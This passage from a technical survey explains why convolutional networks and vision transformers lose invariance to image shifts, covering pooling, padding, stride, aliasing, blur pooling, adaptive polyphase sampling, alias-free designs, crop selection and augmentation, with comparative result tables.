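Σ r(p − d) = Σ r(p),

because both sums add up the same numbers in a different order. A readout that receives only these sums, or the corresponding averages, gives the same label.

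Azulay and Weiss stress that this holds for any pattern, whether or not the network saw anything like it in training. The proof doesn't depend on the weights, so it applies even to a network with random weights. But it assumes that every layer has a stride of one, that the readout receives only sums, and that the image border has no effect, for example because the shift is cyclic or the object has a wide enough empty margin.

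Azulay and Weiss checked the result on CIFAR-10 with two small networks modelled on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. One subsampled its feature maps and the other did not, and both reached about 80% accuracy. They then shrank the images to sizes not seen in training and moved them around on a black background. The output of the network without subsampling did not change as the images moved.

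Removing a network's strides greatly increases the computation it requires, so Azulay and Weiss don't consider it feasible for larger images. Without its strides, VGG-16 would end with maps of 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions instead of 49.

Global average pooling can help even when a network subsamples. In the test by Biscione and Bowers, networks learned objects at the left edge of a canvas. An ordinary VGG-16 without pretraining scored no better than chance across the canvas, but it reached about 98% with global average pooling after its convolutional layers. The proof does not guarantee this result, because VGG-16 still subsamples five times. A network can therefore come close to invariance without meeting every condition of the proof.

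### The readout

A fully connected readout has a separate weight for each position, which violates the proof's second condition. In 2026, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues measured how much this matters by attaching four readouts to the same pretrained VGG-16 filters. They trained the readouts on 60,000 ImageNet photographs and tested them on shifted photographs.

| Version | What the readout receives | Mean accuracy over all shifts (%) | Average loss from shifting (%) |
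|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The final maps, position by position | 64 | 9 |
| Final | The average of each final map | 66.4 | 6 |
| Multi | Averages of the maps after every pooling step | 63.6 | 5 |
| Flat | Everything that Base and Multi receive | 67 | 9 |

Averaging reduced the loss by a third or more and lowered accuracy little or not at all. The Flat version received the same averages as Multi but lost as much as Base, which suggests that a readout will use position information if it is available. The paper's abstract combines the 66.4% accuracy of Final with the 5% loss of Multi, but no version achieved both.

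Alabau-Bosque and colleagues say the remaining sensitivity comes from the grid on which the pooling windows sit. In a simpler test on MNIST, accuracy peaked whenever the shift was a multiple of the window's width and dipped in between. On the ImageNet photographs there may be another cause, because tiling the picture can split an object between opposite edges of the frame. The researchers also conclude that building in invariance is better than relying on data augmentation alone, but the four versions differ only in architecture, so comparing them doesn't test that claim.

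### Padding and the border

Padding can reveal position even when the readout receives only sums. For example, a filter might replace each pixel in a five-pixel strip with its right-hand neighbour, with zeros beyond the ends. The input [0,0,0,0,1] then gives [0,0,0,1,0], which sums to 1. The input [1,0,0,0,0] gives [0,0,0,0,0], which sums to 0, because the copy of the bright pixel would land outside the map, to the left of the first position. The sum therefore shows which end the bright pixel was at.

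Kayhan and van Gemert (2020), in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs*, showed that networks can learn to use this border effect. They trained a network with one layer, one 5 × 5 filter and global max-pooling to classify whether a picture was in the top left or the bottom right of a black canvas, and it did so with no mistakes. In deeper networks, the effect of the border spreads inwards from layer to layer. A ResNet-18 could still distinguish the two positions when they were 128 pixels from the border, which is farther than any pixel in a standard ImageNet input (at most 112 pixels).

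In another experiment, the network had to tell whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one, so the blocks' absolute position in the image was irrelevant. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when red was on the right. Kayhan and van Gemert then tested the network on new images with the same arrangement, and on images with the two heights swapped. Guessing would score 50%.

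| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same heights (%) | Accuracy, swapped heights (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0 | 0.2 |
| Zeros, output the same size as the input | 99.8 | 8.4 |
| Pixels from the opposite side | 73.7 | 73.7 |
| A wider band of zeros, output larger than the input | 89.7 | 89.7 |

With ordinary zero padding or none, the network had learned to use height instead of the order of the colours. The wider band prevents this because the filter applies every weight to every pixel, and no response falls outside the map. In the five-pixel example, the missing copy would appear in an extra position on the left, and the sum would be 1 in both cases.

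Ordinary classifiers also contain information about position, although they aren't trained to report it. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze networks trained on ImageNet and added one small layer, which they trained to map each point's horizontal position. Its output correlated with the true positions at 0.74 for VGG-16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, but at only 0.01 when the layer was applied directly to the photographs. The frozen networks also gave high correlations on plain black and plain white images, so the cue can't have come from the content. Removing the padding from VGG-16 lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38, though some of that fall may have occurred because the network had learned its weights with padding.

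Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021) conclude in *Position, Padding and Predictions* that networks without padding cannot encode position, while Kayhan and van Gemert found such networks the easiest to mislead. Both results can be right because the studies measure different things. Without padding, each value in a feature map depends only on the patch of image beneath it, so on a blank image all the values are equal and none indicates its position. But fewer windows cover a pixel near the edge than one in the middle, so the total response to an object can still depend on how close it is to the border.

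Information about position can survive global average pooling. In *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021), Islam, Kowal and colleagues placed CIFAR-10 pictures in one cell of a black grid and trained a ResNet-18 to name the cell from the averages alone. It was right every time, even with 49 cells. One feature can respond mainly near the top and another mainly near the bottom, so the averages can show where the object is. The network had padding and strides, so this doesn't contradict the proof. Accuracy was also 100% when they padded with copied or mirrored pixels, so the cue doesn't depend on zero padding.

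They then shuffled the order of the averages before the readout. With 49 cells, accuracy in naming the cell fell to 21%, while accuracy in naming the object fell only from 82% to 70%. Islam and colleagues infer that identifying the position depends on the order of the features and that identifying the object mostly does not. But the network had to choose among 49 cells and only ten object categories. With nine cells, the shuffled network named the right cell 79% of the time and the right object 74% of the time, so the number of possible answers may explain much of the difference.

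Padding seems to have a modest effect on how networks classify ordinary photographs. Kayhan and van Gemert trained ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and compared the labels the networks gave each image under diagonal shifts of up to 64 pixels. The wider band of zeros raised consistency from 90.2% to 91.4% for ResNet-50 and from 87.6% to 90.1% for ResNet-34, so most of the inconsistency remained. Biscione and Bowers found only a slight improvement when they used the wider band in a VGG-16 and moved objects much further. With only 50 training photographs per ImageNet class, the wider band raised accuracy from 26.4% to 31.1%, but it made little difference with the full training set.

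### Stride

With strides greater than one, the proof covers only shifts that are multiples of the product of all the strides. In InceptionResNetV2, one of the networks that Azulay and Weiss tested, this product is 60, so exact invariance can be expected for only one in 60² = 3,600 shifts. For other shifts the sum can change, as it did in Zhang's max-pooling example. Azulay and Weiss describe an extreme case, a detector that responds at only one position. With a stride of two, its sum alternates between a positive number and zero as the object moves.

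The hardest result for this view to explain comes from Biscione and Bowers's test, in which ResNet-50 without pretraining failed to recognise objects at new positions, despite having global average pooling. Stride may also be the cause here, because the network's accuracy across the canvas formed a checkerboard, which researchers usually attribute to stride. But Biscione and Bowers say it is unclear why the same pooling works for VGG-16, and DenseNet-121, which also has both strides and global average pooling, did well on most of their datasets without pretraining.

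One possible reason is that some networks produce more blurred maps than others. A response spread over several neighbouring positions loses less when a stride discards half of them. In Azulay and Weiss's example, the final maps of a trained VGG-16 are blurred and their sum stays roughly constant as the object moves, while the maps of two newer networks are sharper and their sums change. The example covers only one image and uses trained networks, so it can't settle why an untrained ResNet-50 fails.

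### Why rotation and scaling are different

The proof works for shifts because a filter's weights stay the same wherever the filter is placed. Rotation changes which weight meets which part of the object. Write f∗x for the map that filter f produces from image x, and let R be a rotation, such as a quarter turn, that the pixel grid allows exactly. Then

f∗(Rx) = R((R⁻¹f)∗x).

The map for the rotated image is a rotated copy of the map that a different filter, R⁻¹f, would produce from the original. For example, a filter with negative weights on the left and positive weights on the right responds to a vertical edge between dark and bright. After a quarter turn the edge is horizontal, so the two sides of the filter cancel and the response is zero, even after summing over positions.

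The sum would stay the same if the filter looked the same after rotation, but such a filter would respond equally to vertical and horizontal edges. A network could instead contain both f and R⁻¹f and process their maps in the same way, but nothing in an ordinary convolutional network requires this.

Scaling raises a similar problem, since an object twice as wide would need filters twice as wide to produce the same responses. It also changes the number of responses. Even if every filter still responded, doubling an object's width and height would roughly double the number of responses along its outline and quadruple the number on its surface. The averages would therefore change by different factors, and a readout could not correct for this by dividing them all by the same number.

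Pooling gives some tolerance to small rotations and changes of size, because these move each part of the object only slightly. This is how Fukushima explained the neocognitron's tolerance of distorted digits. But the tolerance is approximate, and global averaging doesn't extend it. When Alabau-Bosque and colleagues rotated photographs by up to 20°, all four versions of VGG-16 steadily lost accuracy. Base and Flat, which keep the layout of the final maps, held up best, with more than 62% accuracy at 20°. Final did worse and Multi worst, though Multi was also less accurate before any rotation. When they resized the photographs, every version did best at the original size, and Base and Flat were again slightly better on shrunken images.

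## The view that subsampling breaks invariance and filtering restores it

Almost every convolutional network subsamples its feature maps, which breaks the proof's condition on stride. The standard remedy in signal processing is to filter out fine detail before sampling coarsely. Since 2019, researchers have built this filtering into networks in increasingly thorough ways. The most thorough versions never change their label under a cyclic shift, but they sometimes do under realistic shifts. It is therefore still unclear how much of the sensitivity to shifts comes from sampling and how much from the edges of the image.

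### The sampling theorem

Any row of pixels is a sum of slow and fast waves. The fastest wave it can hold alternates at every pixel, so its cycle is two pixels long. According to the sampling theorem, evenly spaced samples determine a signal completely if more than two of them fall in each cycle of its fastest wave.

With a stride of two, only waves with cycles longer than four pixels get enough samples to be represented correctly. Shorter waves appear in the samples as longer ones, an effect called aliasing. For example, in the row [1,0,1,0,1,0,1,0], a stride of two picks out [1,1,1,1]. If the row moves by one pixel, the same stride picks out [0,0,0,0]. The wave has become a constant whose value depends on the row's position.

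The invariance proof covers only shifts that are multiples of s, the product of all the strides, both horizontally and vertically. One in s shifts meets this condition in each direction, so one in s² meets it in both. For VGG-16, s is 2⁵ = 32, so the proof covers one shift in 1,024.

Zhang observed this pattern inside a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10. Every layer before the first subsampling step was exactly equivariant. After that step, equivariance held only for shifts by multiples of two pixels, after the second only for multiples of four, and so on, doubling with each step.

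Azulay and Weiss trained separate readouts on intermediate layers of ImageNet-trained networks and measured how often shifting a photograph by one pixel changed the predicted label. Readouts from early layers changed their label less than 5% of the time, and the rate rose with depth. Deeper layers come after more subsampling but also after more nonlinearities, so the rise could be due to either or both.

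### Shiftable representations

The problem is older than modern networks. Azulay and Weiss quote a 1992 paper by Eero Simoncelli and colleagues on image filters: "We cannot literally expect translation invariance in a system based on convolution and subsampling". Simoncelli and colleagues proposed a weaker property, shiftability, which a system with subsampling can have. Let r(x) be the response of a feature detector at position x, and let the xᵢ be the positions that remain after subsampling. The response is shiftable if one can recover it everywhere by interpolating between the samples:

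r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ).

The formula places a copy of B, a bump of fixed shape, at each sample point and scales it by the sample's value. By the sampling theorem, r can be written this way if it contains no frequencies too high for the coarse grid. The individual samples still change when the object moves, but no information is lost.

Azulay and Weiss prove that global pooling over such samples is invariant. Adding up the responses at all positions gives

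Σₓ r(x) = Σₓ Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ) = Σᵢ r(xᵢ) Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ).

The last step holds because moving a bump doesn't change its sum, so Σₓ B(x − xᵢ) is the same number K for every sample. The left side is the sum without subsampling, which doesn't change when the image shifts. The sum over the coarse grid is the left side divided by K, so it doesn't change either. As before, the proof ignores the image border.

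The result also holds for transformations that move different parts of an object by different amounts, as long as everything a detector responds to moves together. Filtering might therefore also help a little with small rotations and changes of size, because the movement of each small part of the object is then approximately a shift.

### Blurring before subsampling

Zhang's remedy is to insert a blur between the two operations that make up max-pooling with a stride of two. The first operation takes the maximum over a window at every position, which is equivariant, and the second discards every other result. The blur replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours, using weights such as (1,2,1)/4 or (1,4,6,4,1)/16 in each direction.

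In Zhang's example of max-pooling [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1], taking the maximum at every position gives [0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1]. Blurring this with (1,2,1)/4 gives [0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.75, 1, 0.75]. Keeping every second value then gives either [0.5, 1, 0.5, 1] or [0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75], depending on the starting position. These two results are more alike than they would be without the blur, and both sum to 3 instead of 2 and 4.

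The same change works for a convolution with a stride. The layer computes its responses at every position, applies the nonlinearity, blurs the result and then subsamples. Zhang retrained several ImageNet networks this way and compared their labels for two shifted crops of each photograph. The table gives results in per cent for the five-value blur.

| Network | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred |
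|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 78.2 | 82.5 | 56.6 | 56.6 |
| VGG-16 | 88.5 | 90.2 | 71.6 | 72.3 |
| ResNet-18 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 69.7 | 71.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 89.2 | 91.3 | 76.2 | 77.0 |
| DenseNet-121 | 88.8 | 90.4 | 74.4 | 75.0 |

The blur, which adds no trainable weights, raised ResNet-50's consistency by 2.1 points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by 0.6. In a small VGG network, the widest filter added 12% to the running time, whereas removing the strides would multiply the computation in the later layers by 4 to 256.

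The gain in accuracy surprised Zhang, because blurring removes information. Zhang argues that built-in tolerance to shifts acts like extra data augmentation, and the results on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. For a VGG network trained without shifted images, a seven-value blur raised accuracy on shifted images from 87.4% to 93.0%. For one trained with them, the blur lowered accuracy from 93.8% to 93.2%, although consistency rose from 96.6% to 98.8%.

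When Zhang let the network adjust the blur filter's five weights during training, consistency on CIFAR-10 fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, presumably because the training objective does not directly reward consistency.

The blur also helped modestly with other small transformations, as the extension of the proof suggests. In short clips of a slowly rotating picture, it reduced how often ResNet-50 changed its label between successive frames from 6.8% to 5.7%. When the picture changed size, the rate fell from 11.3% to 9.5%.

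### Why thresholding undoes the blur

Blurring fully solves the problem in a network made only of linear filters. Real networks apply a nonlinearity after each filter, and Azulay and Weiss use a single spike to show how this brings the problem back. They blur the spike with the weights (1,4,6,4,1), keep every second value, subtract 5 and replace negative numbers with zero:

| Position of the spike | Before blurring | After blurring | After subsampling | After the threshold |
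|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth place | (0,0,0,1,0,0,0) | (0,1,4,6,4,1,0) | (0,4,4,0) | (0,0,0,0) |
| Third place | (0,0,1,0,0,0,0) | (1,4,6,4,1,0,0) | (1,6,1,0) | (0,1,0,0) |
| Sums | 1 and 1 | 16 and 16 | 8 and 8 | 0 and 1 |

Blurring makes the sums for the two versions equal before the threshold, at 8 each. But one version spreads its response over two samples of 4, while the other concentrates it in one sample of 6, so only the second exceeds the threshold of 5. Azulay and Weiss's table keeps the value 6 after the threshold, whereas subtracting 5 would leave 1, but the sums differ in both cases.

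A better blur would not remove this effect. Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, analyse a smooth wave that needs no filtering before subsampling. If the wave's cycle is 16 pixels long, a stride of two leaves eight samples per cycle, which sum to zero on either of the two possible grids. When the negative samples are set to zero, their formula gives a sum of 2.41 on one grid and 2.61 on the other. The sums differ because removing the negative values creates sharp corners in the wave, which contain frequencies too high for the coarse grid to represent.

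A second blur after the threshold doesn't help, because the high frequencies that the threshold creates have already aliased to low ones. Not every nonlinearity causes this problem. Squaring the samples in this example, instead of thresholding them, gives a sum of 4 on both grids.

### Choosing the grid by its content

Chaman and Dokmanić found a way to avoid the loss of invariance without removing aliasing. With a stride of two, an image has four possible sampling grids, because sampling can start at an even or odd row and an even or odd column. A one-pixel shift moves the content of one grid onto another, so the original and shifted images contain the same four sets of samples in a different order. An ordinary network always uses the first grid, so it gets different samples after the shift.

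Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, chooses the grid whose samples have the largest sum of squares. In Zhang's example, the two grids before blurring contain [0,1,0,1] and [1,1,1,1], with sums of squares of 2 and 4. The layer chooses [1,1,1,1] whether or not the signal has moved. Its output is then identical up to a shift, and so is the output of the next nonlinearity. If every subsampling step works this way and the network ends in global average pooling, a cyclic shift by whole pixels can't change the label.

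Chaman and Dokmanić trained versions of ResNet-18 without shifted images. They then tested them on images cyclically shifted by up to 3 pixels for CIFAR-10 and up to 32 pixels for ImageNet. All results are in per cent.

| Subsampling | CIFAR-10 consistency | CIFAR-10 accuracy | ImageNet consistency | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9 | 92.0 | 80.4 | 64.9 |
| Five-value blur | 98.2 | 94.3 | 87.9 | 66.9 |
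| Adaptive grid | 100 | 94.0 | 100 | 67.1 |
| Adaptive grid and blur | 100 | 94.5 | 99.98 | 67.5 |

The missing 0.02% is ten images out of 50,000 for which two grids tied. Consistency was already 100% before training, so it comes from the architecture and not from the data. Choosing the grid with the smallest sum of squares worked about as well, so the rule only needs to be consistent and doesn't have to select the most informative samples.

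The higher accuracy depends on the training, as it did with Zhang's blur. When Chaman and Dokmanić added shifted images to the CIFAR-10 training data, the ordinary ResNet-50 scored 94.8%, against 94.4% for the version with the adaptive grid and a three-value blur. Comparing the grids also made one pass through ResNet-18 take 46% longer, 11.9 milliseconds instead of 8.2.

### Fractional shifts and polynomial activations

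A moving camera rarely shifts the picture by a whole number of pixels. After a half-pixel shift, none of the four grids contains the original samples, so choosing between them no longer guarantees invariance. In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) therefore try to remove aliasing completely. They treat each feature map as samples of a continuous signal and require every layer to act on that signal in the same way wherever the samples fall.

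The nonlinearity is the hard part because the usual ones create unlimited frequencies, so no grid is fine enough to represent the result exactly. A polynomial creates only a limited range of new frequencies. For example, if the highest frequency in x is F, then x² contains no frequency above 2F.

Michaeli and colleagues therefore use the function a₀ + a₁x + a₂x², with coefficients that the network learns separately for each feature. The layer first interpolates the map onto a finer grid, then applies the polynomial, filters out everything above F and returns the map to the original grid. For a polynomial of degree two, a grid 1.5 times as fine is enough. Some of the waves that squaring creates still alias on that grid, but only into frequencies that the filter removes.

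They made these changes one at a time to ConvNeXt and trained each version on ImageNet. The table shows accuracy and consistency, as percentages, under random cyclic shifts.

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with cyclic padding | 82.1 | 94.8 | 92.0 |
| + polynomial | 81.8 | 95.1 | 92.7 |
| + ideal blur before subsampling | 79.0 | 96.6 | 96.6 |
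| + extra nonlinearity before the first blur | 81.5 | 97.4 | 97.3 |
| + new normalisation | 80.7 | 97.0 | 97.0 |
| + finer grid for the polynomial | 81.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Adaptive grid instead | 82.1 | 99.998 | 93.2 |

The last step in the sequence supports Azulay and Weiss's explanation. The network already filtered its feature maps before every subsampling step, yet about 3% of labels still changed. Those changes disappeared once the nonlinearity was also applied on a fine enough grid.

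The third row shows that careless filtering can reduce accuracy. ConvNeXt has no nonlinearity before its first subsampling step, so a blur there is equivalent to blurring the photograph. Adding a nonlinearity before the blur recovered most of the lost accuracy. Michaeli and colleagues attribute most of the remaining loss to the change in normalisation. The original normalisation rescales each position separately, which is another nonlinearity, while the new version uses one scale for the whole layer.

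An alias-free network is less accurate on ordinary tests but can be more accurate in the worst case. Michaeli and colleagues shifted images by every half-pixel step up to about 31 pixels in each direction. The original network classified 73.7% of images correctly at every position, compared with 79.7% for the version with the adaptive grid and 81.0% for the alias-free version, which matched its accuracy on ordinary tests.

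Training with this method took 418 hours instead of 84, and classifying an image took 9.2 milliseconds instead of 1.4. The adaptive grid needed only 93 hours and 1.6 milliseconds. Michaeli and colleagues expect that more efficient code could narrow the gap considerably.

### Gaussian-Hermite sampling

A more recent method, presented in *Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments* (Singh, Bosilj and Cielniak, 2026), moves the coordinate system along with the content. It represents each feature map as a weighted sum of fixed patterns. Each pattern is a polynomial multiplied by a bell curve, and higher-order patterns contain finer detail. Keeping only the lower orders gives a smaller, smoother map, so the method filters and subsamples in one step.

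These weights would normally change when the content moves, but Singh and colleagues prevent this by centring the patterns on the strongest response in the map. A cyclic shift moves the strongest response and the patterns by the same amount, so the weights stay the same. Unlike the adaptive grid, whose output may shift, this method gives exactly the same output map at every layer. It centres on a whole pixel, so the proof doesn't cover fractional shifts.

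With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the method reached 100% consistency and 95.5% accuracy, compared with 94.5% accuracy for the adaptive grid. With ResNet-20, both reached about 91.7% accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, ResNet-18 scored 77.9% with the method and 77.1% with the adaptive grid.

The small advantage on CIFAR-10 is uncertain. The accuracies that Singh and colleagues list for the older methods match those in Chaman and Dokmanić's paper to two decimal places, so the networks may not have been trained side by side. In a timing test, the new layer took 2.71 milliseconds, compared with 2.56 for the adaptive grid, 0.41 for Zhang's blur and 0.27 for ordinary max-pooling. The computation required grows with the size of the map. Singh and colleagues did not test the method on ImageNet.

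### Vision transformers

Cutting an image into patches 16 pixels wide is equivalent to a convolution with a stride of 16. This step alone limits a vision transformer's exact invariance to one shift in 256, because the shift must be a multiple of 16 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The remedies for convolutional networks can be adapted to vision transformers.

Rojas-Gomez, Lim and colleagues (2023), in *Making Vision Transformers Truly Shift-Equivariant*, extend the adaptive grid. Their model scores every possible position for the patch boundaries, in a way that does not depend on where the image lies, and uses the position with the highest score. It does the same for the windows within which some transformers compare patches, and it measures distances between patches as if opposite edges of the image touched. They report 100% consistency under cyclic shifts by whole pixels. *Reviving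 Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) describes a similar method that shifts the input so that its strongest grid lines up with the corners of the windows.

Michaeli and Soudry extended the alias-free approach to transformers in 2025. Ordinary attention compares patches with one another, which breaks equivariance under fractional shifts. Their attention layer compares features instead, multiplying each pair of feature maps position by position and adding up the products. When the image shifts, both maps shift together and the sum stays the same. These sums determine how the layer mixes the features at each position, so the output shifts with the image.

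They compared three versions of a small transformer called XCiT on ImageNet under cyclic shifts, with results in per cent:

| Version | Accuracy | Consistency, whole pixels | Consistency, half pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 82.0 | 91.4 | 89.8 |
| Adaptive grid | 81.3 | 100 | 94.0 |
| Alias-free | 81.8 | 99.5 | 99.4 |

The alias-free version falls just short of 100% because it keeps a standard nonlinearity, applied on a finer grid. Polynomial nonlinearities would have made the invariance exact, but Michaeli and Soudry found that using them significantly lowered the transformer's accuracy.

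### Smaller gains on ImageNet and unusual images

Azulay and Weiss object that blurring helps much less on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, although it should help everywhere if aliasing causes the failures. When they tested Zhang's networks on shrunken photographs against a black background, a one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15% of the time. For photographs unlike those in the training set, the rate reached 20% even with ordinary crops.

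Zhang's experiments can't show why the datasets differ, because they used cyclic shifts on CIFAR-10 and crops on ImageNet. Chaman and Dokmanić used cyclic shifts on both. For ResNet-18, they found that the five-value blur removed 80% of the inconsistency on CIFAR-10 but only 38% on ImageNet, so crops alone don't explain the difference. However, their ImageNet shifts were up to ten times as large as their CIFAR-10 shifts, and the ImageNet network subsamples by a factor of 32 instead of 8. It also chooses among 1,000 categories, which probably leaves more images close to the boundary between two labels.

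These results suggest that blurring is not a complete remedy, but aliasing could still be a cause, because a blur does not remove the aliasing from later nonlinearities. Chaman and Dokmanić measured consistency on upside-down CIFAR-10 images, which the networks had not seen in training. Consistency fell from 98.2% to 89.2% for the blurred network and from 97.8% to 84.9% for an ordinary network trained on shifted images, while the networks with adaptive grids stayed at 100%. All of the networks classified fewer than half of these images correctly, so perfect consistency often meant giving the same wrong label at every position.

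### Cyclic guarantees and realistic shifts

All the guarantees so far apply to cyclic shifts. A realistic shift replaces a strip of the scene, so the two images no longer contain the same information. Chaman and Dokmanić point out that small differences near the border grow and spread inwards from layer to layer, even in a network that doesn't subsample. No architecture can guarantee invariance to every realistic shift, because the object itself may leave the frame.

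The loss can cancel the advantage of an exact method. When Chaman and Dokmanić used zero padding on CIFAR-10 and filled the gaps left by the shifts with zeros, the consistency of a ResNet-18 using the adaptive grid dropped from 100% to 95.1%. The five-value blur alone also scored 95.1%, and combining the blur with the adaptive grid gave 96.3%.

Michaeli and colleagues reply that cyclic shifts do occur in practice. An object moving across a uniform background produces the same image as a cyclic shift, and so does a panoramic camera turning on the spot. They also found that when they moved a crop window by up to 10 pixels, their network's worst-case accuracy was 2.9 points higher than the original's.

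Shifman and Weiss tested the same alias-free network on realistic shifts of their 1,000 photographs. The table gives the percentage of images for which the result stayed the same under every allowed shift.

| Result and shift size | ConvNeXt-T | Alias-free version |
|---|---|---|
| Label, one pixel | 89.8 | 97.3 |
| Nearest neighbour, one pixel | 59.2 | 89.8 |
| Label, nine pixels | 75.2 | 87.7 |
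| Nearest neighbour, nine pixels | 21.2 | 55.0 |

Shifman and Weiss emphasise that a one-pixel shift can still fool the alias-free network 11% of the time. That figure refers to the nearest neighbour, for which their table gives 10.2%, but the label changed for only 2.7% of images.

The comparison with ConvNeXt-T also suggests roughly how much aliasing contributes to realistic failures, although the two networks differ in padding, normalisation and training as well. At one pixel, removing aliasing eliminated about three quarters of the failures, both for the label (from 10.2% to 2.7%) and for the nearest neighbour (from 40.8% to 10.2%). At nine pixels, it eliminated only about half of the label changes, which fits the idea that border effects matter more as more of the scene is replaced. The alias-free network was also less accurate on these photographs, at 74.9% against 78.3%.

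### Selecting a crop

Shifman and Weiss propose to leave the network alone and stabilise its input. Their method, robust inference by crop selection, works as follows:

1. It gives every crop of a fixed size within the image a score that depends only on the pixels in that crop.
2. It discards crops at the edge of the range and those that don't score higher than all eight of their neighbours.
3. It passes the highest-scoring crop that remains to the network and ignores the rest of the image.

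After a small realistic shift, most of the same crops are still available at new positions. If the method selects the same crop, the network receives exactly the same pixels and gives the same output. The method therefore works whether or not the network has aliasing, so its success is not evidence about what causes the failures.

The score doesn't need to locate the object. One version multiplies the crop by a fixed grid of random numbers, sums the products and takes the remainder after division. Another uses a filter that responds to bright or dark blobs.

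A counting argument gives the bound. An image n pixels wide contains m = n − k + 1 positions for a crop of width k in each direction. Over all shifts of up to Δ pixels, the image and its shifted copies contain (m + 2Δ)² different crops between them, of which (m − 2Δ)² appear in every copy. If the best crop of all is among these shared ones, every copy selects it. If it is equally likely to be anywhere, the probability that no shift changes the output is at least

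((m − 2Δ) / (m + 2Δ))².

For a 224-pixel image, a 140-pixel crop and one-pixel shifts, m is 85 and the bound is (83/87)² ≈ 91%. The guarantee is an average over images and assumes that the scores behave as if they were random, which may be only approximately true of real scores.

The results at one pixel were better than the bound because a network often assigns two different crops to the same class. The table shows the effect of the blob filter in per cent, with the original figure first.

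| Model | Accuracy | Label, worst shift | Nearest neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-T | 78.3 → 72.9 | 89.8 → 97.9 | 59.2 → 94.3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 83.5 → 78.9 | 94.4 → 98.5 | 65.6 → 95.0 |
| OpenCLIP | 69.3 → 65.8 | 85.4 → 97.8 | 57.0 → 94.6 |
| DINOv2 | 84.1 → 82.4 | 93.5 → 98.8 | 62.4 → 95.1 |

Shifman and Weiss say the method lowers accuracy by about 1%, but every model in the table lost more than that. Depending on the score, DINOv2 lost 1.5 or 1.7 points, OpenCLIP lost 1.6 or 3.6, and the two ConvNeXt models lost between 4.5 and 5.4. The method needs no retraining, and its only extra computation is a simple score for each crop.

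Larger crops would reduce the loss of accuracy but weaken the guarantee. With the usual 224-pixel crop from a 256-pixel photograph, Shifman and Weiss expect no loss, but the formula gives a bound of only 78%.

For cyclic shifts, the method can include crops that wrap around the edges. The set of crops is then the same after every shift by whole pixels, so consistency is exactly 100%. DINOv2 scored 83.9% on ImageNet with this version, compared with 84.1% without crop selection. Shifman and Weiss list the alias-free ConvNeXt at 82.1% in their comparison, but Michaeli and colleagues reported that accuracy for the adaptive grid and 81.0% for their alias-free network.

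For realistic shifts, the guarantee weakens quickly as the shift grows. At nine pixels, the bound for 140-pixel crops falls to 42%. DINOv2 with the blob filter predicted the same label under every such shift for 89% of images, compared with 84% without crop selection. The nearest neighbour stayed the same for 63% of images with crop selection, compared with 27% without it.

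## The view that invariance is learned from varied training images

One view is that a network will learn whatever invariance the task requires if it is trained on images of objects in enough positions, sizes and orientations, so its architecture matters little. Shifman and Weiss attribute this view to the developers of CLIP and to Gunasekar (2022), who wrote in *Generalization to translation shifts* that with ultra-large datasets, "accuracy/robustness might naturally come from dataset size itself rather than model priors". Gunasekar gave this as a reason for experimenting on small datasets, not as a finding, so evidence for it has to come from other work.

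### How altered copies enter the training loss

During training, a loss ℓ(f(x), y) measures how wrong the network's output for image x is, given the correct label y. It is usually minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to y. Augmentation replaces x with a transformed copy Tx and draws a new T each time the image comes up. Over many passes, training therefore approximately minimises

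average loss = the mean over x and T of ℓ(f(Tx), y).

Since y stays the same for every T, lowering this loss pushes the network towards the same answer for all the copies.

The usual augmentation for ImageNet is the random resized crop, the enlarged crop that Touvron and colleagues studied. The crop covers between 8% and 100% of the photograph's area. Its random position shifts the object, and the resizing enlarges the object's area by up to 12.5 times (1/0.08). The standard recipe adds left-right flips but no rotation, so a network can learn about rotation only from the photographs themselves.

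Bouchacourt, Ibrahim and Morcos (2021), in *Grounding inductive biases in natural images*, trained a ResNet-18 with the parts of this augmentation separated:

| Training images | ImageNet accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Central crop of fixed size (no augmentation) | 63.5 |
| Central crop of random size | 67.8 |
| Randomly placed crop of fixed size | 67.9 |
| Random shift of up to 30%, then central crop | 69.1 |
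| Random resized crop | 70.1 |

Random shifts alone produced 86% of the accuracy gain from the full augmentation. This is surprising if convolution already makes a network invariant to shifts. But shifted copies also give the network more images to learn from, so higher accuracy doesn't prove that the network became more invariant.

A low average loss does not guarantee that the network is right in every position. Suppose an image has ten allowed positions. Network A gives the correct label a probability of 0.99 in nine of them and 0.05 in the tenth, while network B gives it 0.70 in all ten. The average loss is 0.31 for A and 0.36 for B, so training on random copies favours A, although A fails in one position and B in none. The alternative is to minimise

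worst-case loss = the mean over x of the maximum over T of ℓ(f(Tx), y),

which is 3.00 for A and 0.36 for B.

### Training on the worst of ten transformations

Finding the true maximum would require a grid search for every image at every step of training. Engstrom and colleagues approximated it by drawing ten random transformations of each image and training on the one with the highest loss. They compared this with ordinary augmentation, which draws one random transformation per image from the same range of shifts and rotations of up to 30°. They also tried a vote, in which the network classifies several slightly shifted and rotated copies of a test image and the most frequent label is used. The table shows accuracy in per cent on unaltered images and under the worst transformation in the grid.

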